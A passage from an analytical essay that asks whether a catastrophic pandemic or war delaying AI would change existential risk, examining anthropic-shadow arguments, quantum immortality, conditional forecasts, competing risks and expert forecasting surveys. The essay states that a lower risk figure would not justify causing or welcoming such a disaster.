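value of a statistical life = [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] / [(1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*) + *p* *v*′(*w*)],

where *u* is the value of wealth to someone who lives, *v* is its value if they die, for example to their heirs, and the primes mark the value of a little more wealth in each case. If everyone dies, there are no heirs, so *v*′ is zero. A person with a 95% chance of dying should then pay 20 times as much for a small reduction in that risk as someone with almost no chance of dying, because the money will probably be useless anyway. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. Martin and Pindyck set it aside because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying, but a 95% chance of extinction would make it very large.

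Their model includes neither AI nor extinction, so it measures the harm of the deaths but not the benefit of any delay. In the running example, the pandemic gives a person a 10% risk of dying and lowers the later risk of extinction by 1.6 percentage points. If only people now alive count, the same value of life applies to both risks, so no choice of *s* makes that exchange worthwhile.

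## Whether survivors should expect to see events that halt AI

Some writers argue that people should expect to see a war or disaster stop AI, because if AI is deadly, only futures in which something stopped it will have anyone left to observe them. This claim grew out of an argument about the distant past. It goes further than planning for futures with survivors or betting on them, because it would change what we should forecast for next year.

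### The anthropic shadow

Scientists use traces of past catastrophes, among other evidence, to estimate how often asteroids and supervolcanoes cause them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that such estimates are too low, because no one can find traces of a catastrophe that would have prevented their own existence.

If 2,000 planets each had a 50% chance of a huge eruption in the last million years, and each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone, we would expect eruptions on 1,000 planets, with survivors on 100 of them. The other 1,000 planets would have had no eruption, so 1,100 would be inhabited today. Only 100 of those, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their records. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

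In general, the ratio is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, where *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of surviving it. The ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues thought that we can take no reassurance from the historical record about catastrophes that nobody could survive. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has withstood more energetic natural collisions for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues rejected this argument because nobody would be here if those collisions had destroyed the Earth.

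Their paper is mainly about past natural catastrophes, and they thought we could generally learn little from deep history about dangers that people create. It does not predict a lucky disaster that halts AI.

### Why survivors can read their records in the ordinary way

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that survivors tend to find fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but he denies that they should raise their estimates to correct for this. Survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare, and counting that evidence cancels the correction.

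To see why, suppose that 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 safer planets each have a 10% chance. As before, nine in ten eruptions kill everyone on the planet. People don't know which kind of planet they live on.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an eruption | 500 | 100 | 5 to 1 |
| Had an eruption and survivors | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
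| Had no eruption | 500 | 900 | 5 to 9 |
| Inhabited today | 550 | 910 | about 3 to 5 |

People who find an eruption in their records should put the odds that their planet is dangerous at 5 to 1. An outsider who could see all 2,000 planets, including the dead ones, would give the same odds for any planet that had an eruption. Eruptions killed everyone on nine tenths of the planets they struck in both groups, so the ratio of dangerous planets to others is the same among the survivors as among all the planets struck.

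The shadow appears only if we leave out part of the evidence. Among inhabited planets, 1 in 11 dangerous ones and 1 in 91 safer ones have had an eruption, so a past eruption seems to favour the dangerous kind by about 8 to 1. But an inhabited planet was already more likely to be a safer one, by 910 to 550, and combining the two ratios brings the odds back to 5 to 1 in favour of danger. Thomas calls leaving out the second ratio a form of base-rate neglect. The factor of 5.5 is right for predicting what survivors will find when the chance of an eruption is already known to be 1/2. Someone who finds a rate of 1/11 in a long record should still estimate the chance at about 1/11.

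Another critic makes the same point by supposing that some catastrophes permanently turn the sky green instead of killing people. People under a blue sky would also find fewer catastrophes than average, but once they had counted them, they would learn nothing more about the rate from the colour of the sky.

A defender of the anthropic shadow could answer that people can see a green sky but can't observe their own extinction. Thomas replies with a thought experiment about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Both study the same record of eruptions on Earth. Jill can clearly use it in the ordinary way to estimate how often eruptions happen. Jack can do the same, because his only extra evidence is that he is Jack, which is irrelevant to volcanoes.

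The critic who proposed the green sky also considers a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random and survives the first round. If surviving gave the player no evidence about which gun they had, switching guns for a second round would be as safe as keeping the same one. But a player who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 2 for a player who plans to keep the same gun.

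The shadow returns under special assumptions. Suppose either every planet in the universe is dangerous or every planet is safer, and people treat themselves as randomly chosen from everyone at the same stage of their planet's history. With enough planets, some people are certain to reach that stage either way, so survival isn't evidence for either possibility and the odds stay at about 8 to 1. But it's hard to say who on another planet is at "the same stage", and a different comparison group gives a different answer. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts the shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which leaves at least millions of years.

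This dispute affects the low estimate of natural extinction risk that Rodriguez used to work out the chance of recovery. Ord and two colleagues, who made the estimate, had tested whether the shadow might distort it. Thomas argues that it needs no correction. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival favour a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one, whether or not early humans could have studied their own past.

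The same reasoning applies to human-made dangers. Jessica Taylor's post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* supposes that the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, with each equally likely at the start. It then applies the two best-known theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who ever lives in your universe. The self-indication assumption adds that you are more likely to be in a universe with more people. Under both, humanity's survival of the Cold War favours the lower risk by 90 to 1. The shift is this large because one of the assumed risks is as high as 99%. With risks of 20% and 5%, survival would favour the lower one by only 95 to 80.

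Taylor also describes a test that Michael Vassar suggested. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuilt, so in a very dangerous world, most people would be living after one had already happened. If an anthropic shadow were hiding a high risk, we would expect to find traces of an earlier nuclear war, and there are none.

### The sleeper and the digit of π

A shadow over the future requires some reason to take survival for granted. One possible reason is quantum immortality, which usually relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch. If a quantum event determines whether someone dies, the person lives in at least one branch. Proponents say that since nobody can experience being dead, the person should expect to find themselves alive. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) argues that any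 sufficiently large universe would be enough, as long as a distant copy of a person counts as that person.

In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin set a puzzle for people who believe this and also expect AI to kill everyone. Before going to sleep, someone guesses the tenth digit of π. During the night, seven quantum coins are tossed, and the sleeper dies without waking unless the guess was right or all seven coins land heads.

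The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the chance of seven heads is 1 in 128. Of 1,280 sleepers, 128 guess correctly and wake. The other 1,152 guess wrongly, and about nine of them wake because they get seven heads. About 93.4% of those who wake therefore guessed correctly. But if the sleeper is sure of waking, this seems to mean they should already be 93.4% confident in a blind guess, which is absurd.

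The digit of π is the same in every branch, but the coins land differently across branches. A believer in quantum immortality could therefore reason that a wrong guess doesn't matter, because the sleeper will wake in some branch where seven heads come up. Since the guess is probably wrong, the coins are the most likely cause of survival.

The two answers come from two ways of counting. Suppose ten sleepers each guess a different digit. The first way counts every sleeper who wakes in at least one branch. That includes all ten, nine of whom survive only because of the coins. The second way weights each sleeper by the share of their branches in which they wake. The one who guessed correctly wakes in every branch and each of the others in only 1/128 of theirs, so the correct guess accounts for 1/(1 + 9/128), or 93.4%, of the waking.

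In the comparison with AI, the digit stands for whether alignment is easy. If it is, people who expect doom are wrong in every branch. The coins stand for luck that differs between branches, such as a war that stops AI development. Miller and Turchin see three ways out of the puzzle:

- give up on estimating the likeliest cause of survival
- accept that believing in one's own survival can reveal a digit of π
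- accept a "future anthropic shadow", in which chance events that will help a person survive are already becoming visible

They think the third deserves serious consideration because the other two are so unsatisfactory. Their example is the danger of a war over Taiwan, which could pause AI development everywhere because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. But they admit that they have not proved the idea and that it isn't clear how later survival could influence what people see now.

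One commenter explains the puzzle without any such influence. The guess has a 10% chance of being right when the sleeper makes it and a 93.4% chance once the sleeper has woken, and anyone could check both numbers by repeating the experiment. The sleeper gains new evidence by waking, not by expecting to wake whatever the digit turns out to be.

### Whether many worlds make survival certain

Accepting many worlds doesn't commit anyone to quantum immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* contrasts the physicist Max Tegmark, who accepts both, with the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace, who accept only many worlds. Carroll argues that the branches in which a person dies are as real as the others and just as much a part of that person's future, so we have no reason to ignore them.

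A more technical objection uses the Born rule, which gives each branch a weight. Wallace has argued that rational people should treat these weights like ordinary probabilities. On this view, a branch with a weight of 1/128 matters as much as a 1 in 128 chance, even if the person dies in the other branches.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the immortalists by separating the question of what will happen from the question of which futures I will find myself in. It accepts that the Born rule answers the first question but argues that branches without the person are irrelevant to the second. Anyone who disagrees must believe either that personal identity involves more than psychological continuity or that it is irrational to care only about branches one will experience. These commitments may be a problem for Carroll and Wallace, who prefer a theory with few extra assumptions.

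Even if this defence succeeds, it doesn't support a forecast of war. It covers idealised cases in which death occurs at the instant of branching, so nobody experiences the fatal branch. A war that stopped AI would begin months or years before AI would otherwise have killed anyone. People in the branches without a war would be alive throughout that time and would see that no war had come.

One of Miller and Turchin's commenters argued that quantum immortality would not change the odds of earlier events and would only turn the moment of death into a narrow escape, so a person might go through one near-death after another. Turchin answered that if quantum coins decide whether the sleeper survives, the sleeper is more likely to escape through a branch with seven heads than through an equipment fault. That may be right for the sleeper, but a person whom AI is about to kill can also escape even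 if nothing has stopped AI. *Quantum Immortality and AI Risk*, a sequel from October 2025, describes an AI that kills nearly everyone but fails to kill one person, or keeps that person alive as a hostage.

### A war over Taiwan as a prediction

The blogger Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, makes the boldest version of the claim without relying on quantum immortality. He starts from the strong self-sampling assumption, which applies to moments of experience rather than whole people. Under this assumption, your present moment is a random pick from all past, present and future moments. Futures in which humanity survives could contain vastly more moments of experience than futures that end soon, and the inhabitants of surviving futures might remember or simulate our time. Karlin concludes that we probably live in the past of a surviving future.

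Karlin adds three premises: advanced AI is near, it is dangerous, and alignment is hard. If all three are true, something must hold AI back in most futures that have survivors, so he thinks we should take seriously the possibility that a catastrophe will do so by the early 2030s. He thinks the most likely catastrophes are a war between the United States and China and an act of bioterrorism linked to AI that leads to a worldwide taboo. His argument doesn't imply that any particular person will live. Most people now alive could die, as long as later people remember or simulate them.

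Karlin guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades. The five-year guess applies only if the war comes before AI is substantially speeding up AI research, and AI may already be doing so.

Much of Karlin's evidence for a coming war is ordinary political analysis that doesn't depend on a theory of observers. He points to rising armed conflict, China's military growth, and Russia's discovery that it could sustain a bloody war by paying volunteers large sums. In May 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 at 13%. Karlin's own range, before adding the effects of an AI race, was roughly 10–50% by 2050.

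He also finds it suspicious that the chip industry is concentrated in Taiwan, which two great powers might fight over. Texas Instruments nearly failed to agree on a factory there after a bad-tempered first meeting in 1968, and he suggests that the shadow may explain why the deal went through. But anyone who looks through history for unlikely turning points will find plenty, including many that helped AI.

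A commenter called the theory "literal magic" under a new name, no different from saying that God protects civilisation through the power of the soul. Turchin replied that life on Earth has survived 4 billion years of asteroids, supervolcanoes and changes in the Sun's brightness. The commenter answered that observer selection explains this no better than divine intervention does. Thomas's simpler reading is that a long record without a fatal catastrophe suggests such catastrophes are rare.

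Turchin is sympathetic to the idea of a future shadow but thought Karlin's five years far too short. Under the strong self-sampling assumption, the number of observers matters, so the people who lived after the war would have to greatly outnumber those who lived before it. He thought this would require civilisation to stay near its present level for about a thousand years, which might happen if drones kept destroying every large data centre and chip factory.

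Rough numbers support him. If 100 billion people have lived so far, for an average of 25 years each, they have lived 2.5 trillion years in total. Five more years with 8 billion people alive would add 0.04 trillion, less than 2%. A thousand more years at that population would add 8 trillion, over three times the total so far.

Karlin could reply that the extra observers would come later, once the survivors had built AI safely. That reply works only if the delay makes safe AI much more likely. But he expects such a catastrophe to bring dark and conspiratorial politics, and he doubts that the survivors would use the time for alignment. If they didn't, most of the delayed futures would also end in extinction, and few would contain the vast populations his argument depends on. He also grants that the theory may be false.

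### Given survival, or from where we stand now

If humanity turns out to have survived, events that delayed AI are more likely to have happened. This is ordinary conditioning, as in the earlier example where assuming survival raised the probability of a catastrophe from 2% to 3.9%. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that we should already put the probability of such a catastrophe at 3.9%.

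One of Miller and Turchin's commenters used an analogy that makes the second statement seem harmless. If a truthful genie told you that you would become immortal, you would be right to raise your estimate of the probability of a war over Taiwan, and the commenter thought learning that quantum immortality is true should have the same effect. But the genie would give a different answer to someone who was going to die. Quantum immortality promises survival to everyone, in branches with a war and in branches without one, so learning that it is true gives you no evidence about which kind of branch you are in.

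Surviving futures also don't become more likely because they contain more people, under either the self-sampling or the self-indication assumption. In an example from *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, humanity will number either 1 billion or 1 trillion people in total, with equal probability, and you find that you are among the first billion. Under the self-sampling assumption, the smaller total becomes 1,000 times as likely as the larger, because being that early would be unusual among a trillion people. The self-indication assumption first favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1, but your early position cancels this exactly, leaving the two totals equally likely.

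| Assumption about observers | Effect of a large surviving future on today's forecast of a delaying event |
|---|---|
| Self-sampling | None or a reduction |
| Self-indication | None |
| Surviving futures simulate our time in huge numbers | Can raise it |
| You are a random pick from whole timelines, and your early position doesn't count against long ones | Can raise it |

Turchin discusses the third and fourth assumptions. The third requires that surviving civilisations run such simulations and that the simulated people are conscious, which Karlin lists among his own doubts. The fourth departs from the usual practice of using everything one knows, including the date. A commenter objected that people who reasoned this way would expect to predict fair coin tosses better than chance and lose money betting on them.

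The same objection applies to bets on war. Suppose the probability of a war that delays AI next year is 2%, and someone raises their forecast to 3.9% because of what happens in later years. They would pay up to 3.9 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the war happens. The bet is settled next year, before AI has killed anyone, so people are there to win or lose in every branch. The ticket pays in 2% of them, and someone who bought many such tickets at 3.9 cents would lose about half their money.

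## Why conditional forecasts and risk totals mislead

Conditions other than survival can also distort a forecast. People often ask when someone expects advanced AI "conditional on" no other catastrophe happening first. In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, Scott Garrabrant (2018) hoped to make readers cringe at that question. Garrabrant thinks most people instead answer when AI would arrive in a world where other catastrophes never happen, which is a more useful question but not the one being asked.

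### Alice's two dates

In Garrabrant's example, Alice thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years if nothing stops it. She thinks the same about a nuclear war that causes extinction. The two dates are independent, but whichever event comes first prevents the other. If Alice ignores war, her median date for AGI is year 50.

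If she instead assumes that war doesn't come first, she has to discard every future in which it does. Those are mostly futures with late AGI dates, because a late date leaves more time for a war. AGI arriving in year *t* stays in her forecast only if the war would have come later, which has a probability of 1 − *t*/100. The chance that AGI has arrived by year *t*, given that war doesn't come first, is then

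1 − (1 − *t*/100)².

This reaches one half at *t* = 100(1 − 1/√2), so the median is about year 29. The mean is 100/3, or about year 33. Garrabrant gives 33 as the median, but the error doesn't affect the argument. The condition moves Alice's date about 20 years earlier, although she has learned nothing about AI.

Garrabrant suggests another procedure, in which the forecaster draws a future at random. If it ends in war at some date, the forecaster replaces it with a random future in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened by that date, and repeats this until AGI comes first. For Alice, this brings the median back to 50. One reader asked what the procedure would measure if AGI and war shared causes, such as the pace of technology or the state of world politics.

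Another reader described a stranger result, in which making a possible disaster worse makes the forecast earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that someone expects people to reach another planet in 50 years, but sees a 30% chance of a disaster that would delay this. If the delay is 20 years, the average forecast is 56 years, and if it is 100 years, the average is 80. But once the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, a forecast conditional on no catastrophe excludes it, and the average drops back to 50.

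The imagined pandemic is on this kind of boundary, because forecasters usually define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A pandemic that killed 9% and delayed AI would make the forecast later, while one that killed 11% would be excluded from it.

Researchers still ask for dates this way, sometimes for good reasons. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the probability that most members of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the date if they do. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if the panel does agree, a median date of 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% of futures in which the panel doesn't agree before 2100 moves the median date to the late 2050s. A catastrophe that postponed AGI to 2090 would make the conditional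 date later, but one that postponed it to 2110 would only lower the 80%.

### What a record of first events can't reveal

Statisticians call such events competing risks, because the first to happen prevents or alters the others. For example, *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains that a patient who dies from a returning cancer can no longer die from the treatment, so nobody can observe when the treatment would have killed them.

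Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that records of exactly when every individual died, and from what cause, cannot alone show how long they would have lived if only one of the causes had existed. A model in which the causes are independent will fit any such records perfectly, but this is not evidence of independence, because infinitely many models in which the causes are linked will fit them equally well.

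Suppose there are many planets whose histories match Alice's beliefs. AGI came first on half of them and war came first on the other half, at the dates she would expect. Historians want to know when AGI would have arrived if there had been no wars.

| When AGI would have arrived on the planets where war came first | Median date of AGI without war |
|---|---|
| At a time unrelated to the war | Year 50 |
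| Just after the war | Year 29 |
| Not within the century | Year 100 |

The second row might be true if the same arms race drives both AGI and war, and the third if societies that fight nuclear wars are too badly organised to build AGI. The historians would find identical records in all three cases. Garrabrant's procedure uses only what happened first and when, so it would also give year 50 in all three. That date would be right if AGI and war were independent, but the procedure gives it whether or not they are.

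The error can be large even with perfect data. In one version of Tsiatis's example, 37% of individuals would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units) if only the first disease existed, but a calculation that wrongly assumes the diseases are independent gives 14%.

Data on other characteristics of each individual can sometimes reveal how the risks are linked, and *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which this is possible. But this requires data on many individuals, and humanity has only one history. In the period of modern AI, that history includes COVID-19 but no catastrophe that killed close to a tenth of humanity.

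Doctors often avoid the problem by reporting the share of patients who die from each cause while all the causes are present. Forecasters can do the same by estimating the chance that each catastrophe happens first. But the argument about delay depends on comparing a world with the pandemic to the same world without it, and estimates of which catastrophe happens first don't include that comparison.

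### Adding up the risks

Even a simple total requires knowing how the risks are related. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These chances add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If each chance is exactly 10%, the chance that at least one of the 18 happens is 85% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together.

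A comment on *some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out that people can survive one catastrophe and then face another, so the probabilities of separate catastrophes can add up to more than the probability of at least one occurring. For example, a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 could be followed by an engineered pandemic in 2060.

Risk totals can also mislead because extinction can happen only once. Suppose AI and nuclear war would each have a 10% chance of causing extinction if the other danger didn't exist. If they are independent, the total is 19%, and removing the danger of nuclear war lowers it by 9 points instead of 10, because in some futures AI would have killed everyone anyway. If both dangers threaten exactly the same futures, the total is 10%, and removing only one doesn't lower it.

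It may also be unclear which cause to assign a catastrophe to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others saw the other dangers as largely separate from AI. If AI helped someone design a virus, the two groups might assign the same deaths to different causes.

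Even a correct total doesn't show where the risk comes from, which matters most here. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells the story of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two people could agree that AI risk is 20% but disagree about how the pandemic would affect it. Someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from unsolved technical problems has reason to expect a delay to help, while someone who thinks it comes from hostility between governments has reason to fear the aftermath.

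### Evidence and effect

Even if forecasters correctly estimated existential risk in worlds with and without a great pandemic, the difference between the two estimates wouldn't be the pandemic's effect, because it would also reflect how those worlds differed beforehand. For example, a badly governed world is probably more likely both to suffer a pandemic and to mishandle AI.

The following figures are illustrative, ignore background risk, and give an average AI risk of 20% without the pandemic, as in the running example.

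| | Well-governed worlds | Badly governed worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible worlds | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the pandemic | 2% | 10% |
| AI risk without the pandemic | 15% | 40% |
| AI risk with the pandemic | 13.5% | 36% |

The pandemic lowers AI risk by a tenth in both kinds of world. But if it happens, the probability that the world is badly governed rises from 20% to 0.02/0.036, or about 56%. The risk given the pandemic is therefore 0.56 × 36% + 0.44 × 13.5%, or 26%. Given no pandemic, it is 19.7%. Someone comparing these forecasts would conclude that the pandemic adds more than six points of risk. But without the pandemic, the risk in those same worlds would have been about 29%, so the pandemic lowered it by almost three points.

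The bias could also run the other way. A pandemic can delay AI only if AI hasn't arrived yet, so a pandemic that delayed AI in 2060 would mean that AI had already taken longer than many people expect. If slow progress gives people more time to prepare, existential risk given that pandemic might be low even if the pandemic itself did only harm.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses elections to explain the same problem. Forecasters may predict a bad economy if the Democrats win because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad. The post suggests forecasting each combination of background conditions separately, then comparing cases that differ only in who wins. In the table, this means comparing 15% with 13.5% and 40% with 36%, which gives the right answer. But ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters, though AI forecasters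 could handle them. The method also works only if the forecasters think of the conditions that matter.

Nobody can check such a forecast against the real world, because only one of the two outcomes happens. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Success in Freeciv would be encouraging, but it would not show that the same forecasters can judge the aftermath of a pandemic.

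### How little it takes to change the sign

In the running example, the pandemic lowers total risk from 20% to 18.4% if *e*, the chance that it directly causes extinction, is zero and *m*, the multiplier for worse or better conditions, is 1. These and other inputs to the risk equation vary in the table. All the values are illustrative.

| Change to the running example | Total risk | Compared with 20% |
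|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | Lower |
| *m* = 0.9 | 16.6% | Lower |
| *m* = 1.1 | 20.2% | Higher |
| *e* = 1% | 19.2% | Lower |
| *e* = 1% and *m* = 1.1 | 21.0% | Higher |
| Two-year delay | 19.4% | Lower |
| Two-year delay and *e* = 1% | 20.2% | Higher |
| Safety work removes 0.2 points a year, not 0.4 | 19.4% | Lower |
| Background risk of 0.5% a year, not 0.1% | 20.0% | About the same |

If *e* is 1%, the *m* that cancels the benefit of a five-year delay falls from about 1.09 to about 1.04. For a two-year delay, an *e* of 1% is enough to cancel the benefit, and the total returns to 20% only if conditions make AI about 1% safer.

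An *e* of 1% is not especially high. Once a pandemic has ended with a tenth of humanity dead, *e* is zero, but an estimate made in advance has to include pandemics that turn out far worse. In the 2008 survey that Tomasik reproduces, dividing the median answers for extinction by those for a billion deaths gives an *e* of about 1% for natural pandemics and 20% for engineered ones. These figures are rough, but the uncertainty they suggest is much larger than the differences that matter in the table.

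The errors may also be linked. A pandemic disruptive enough to delay AI by five years would probably also damage institutions more, so a long delay and a high *m* may go together. Choosing the best plausible value for each input separately could therefore produce a combination that is very unlikely to occur in a real pandemic.

### What forecasters have been asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the experts' median forecasts were 20% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for extinction, while the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast suggests that roughly three in ten such catastrophes would end in extinction according to the experts, and one in nine according to the superforecasters.

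Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) addresses severity more directly. Forecasters gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if one happens, will kill at least 95% of people. On similar questions, they gave 1% for a climate disaster and 22% for an AI catastrophe. These numbers are relevant to *e* because they concern how bad the catastrophe itself would be, but they don't cover how the survivors would later handle AI.

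More recent surveys have added conditions about AI. In May and June 2026, the panel for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered two scenarios for AI in 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 if it is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasters on both sides of the debate agreed that faster progress adds risk by leaving less time to adapt.

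The scenarios describe how far AI has come but not why, so this doesn't show that every delay reduces the risk fivefold. Progress could be slow in a peaceful and prosperous world because the remaining problems are hard. A world where progress is equally slow because a pandemic has killed 800 million people might be much more dangerous.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a similar project in September 2026, with four leading AI models as the forecasters. Their combined forecast was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe that deadly from any cause. The panel's experts had given 2% and 4.2%. The individual models' forecasts for the AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

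The models also forecast how capable the best AI would be six months later. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. That factor may be unreliable. AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse on conditional ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. They have probably improved since, but nobody has published by how much.

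None of these projects has asked for *m*, or for the pandemic's total effect. A suitable question would ask for the eventual chance of an existential catastrophe in two worlds that differ only in whether a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity before a given date. It would also need a very late deadline. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert's forecast for an AI catastrophe rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050, or about 0.2 points a year. A five-year delay could therefore lower the 2050 figure by about one point by moving some catastrophes past the deadline, even if it prevented none.

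### Why the forecasts don't converge

People who have studied the question closely still disagree by huge factors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to 1, whereas the running example requires an estimate of *m* accurate to within a few per cent.

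The way researchers ask can matter even more. A reader of the 2022 tournament's results pointed to a finding that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who are more used to probabilities, but another reader replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous.

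Individual track records don't show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their views on long-term risk, and finds almost no correlation. Superforecasters were worse than experts at predicting AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while experts gave 8.6%. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' AI timelines, but someone can expect powerful AI soon and still think it will be safe.

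*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives a deeper reason for the disagreement. Evidence brings people's estimates closer together when their theories predict different observations. If advanced AI is fatal under one theory and safe under another, but both predict an uneventful period until it arrives, each uneventful year leaves the odds between them unchanged. Two people who start at 80% and 20% for the fatal theory therefore keep those estimates throughout that period.

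The essay overstates the point when it says that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change this. If AI brought a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be only about 1 in 23,000, so surviving that long would be strong evidence against that theory. The argument works for theories that place all the danger beyond some level of capability AI hasn't reached, as many arguments about superintelligence do.

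New evidence can even move people's risk estimates further apart. In the essay's example, an AI discovers many unknown flaws in software. One person raises their estimate of the risk because they conclude that AI's abilities are outpacing human control, while another lowers theirs because they expect the alarm to lead to regulation. A pandemic would probably have a similar effect, since some people would see it as proof that institutions are failing and others would expect it to finally make institutions act.

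### Cluelessness and motivated reasoning

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for deep ignorance of an action's long-run effects. Some of that ignorance is harmless. Delaying a stranger for a minute might change which children are born, and so all of later history, but there is no reason to expect the change to be good rather than bad, and the possibilities can cancel out. The pandemic is a harder case because there are specific reasons to expect both lower risk, from more time for safety research, and higher risk, from an arms race, and there is no reason to assume that the two are equally strong.

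Someone in this position could give a range instead of a single number. If *m* might be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.25, total risk after a five-year delay is between 16.6% and 22.9%. Because that range includes 20%, they still can't tell whether the pandemic raises or lowers the risk. Taking the midpoint would give an answer, but it assumes that both ends of the range are equally plausible, and nobody knows whether they are.

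Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, similarly doubts forecasts of AI catastrophe in general. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", although she suspects the superforecasters' low estimates are closer to the truth. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) objects that these probabilities, unlike most forecasts that policymakers see, don't come from a validated method. That criticism applies to every value in the running example. The equation is still useful for finding which assumptions determine the answer, but it can't make them more reliable.

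When the evidence is this weak, forecasts can depend more on what people want to believe. Véliz calls predictions "wishful" for this reason. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly changed either side's views, despite payments for persuasive arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were.

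There are also more ordinary explanations. Participants later recalled that replies often took more than a week, that other people's hasty notes were hard to read, and that they knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The two groups had also probably begun with different assumptions, since 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

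Someone desperate for more time may want to believe that even a disaster would help by causing delay, and someone appalled by that thought may want to believe that it couldn't. Either can get the answer they want by changing *m* slightly, without making an obvious mistake. An *m* of 1.05 gives a total risk of 19.3%, and an *m* of 1.15 gives 21.1%. Writing down *m* before calculating the total would make it harder to pick a value that gives the preferred answer, but it wouldn't make the value more accurate.

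## What follows for preventing pandemics, and why a lower figure would not justify one

Even if someone established that the imagined pandemic would lower existential risk from 20% to 18.4%, that wouldn't settle how much governments should spend on preventing pandemics. Nor would it justify causing, welcoming or allowing such a disaster.

### The ordinary case for prevention

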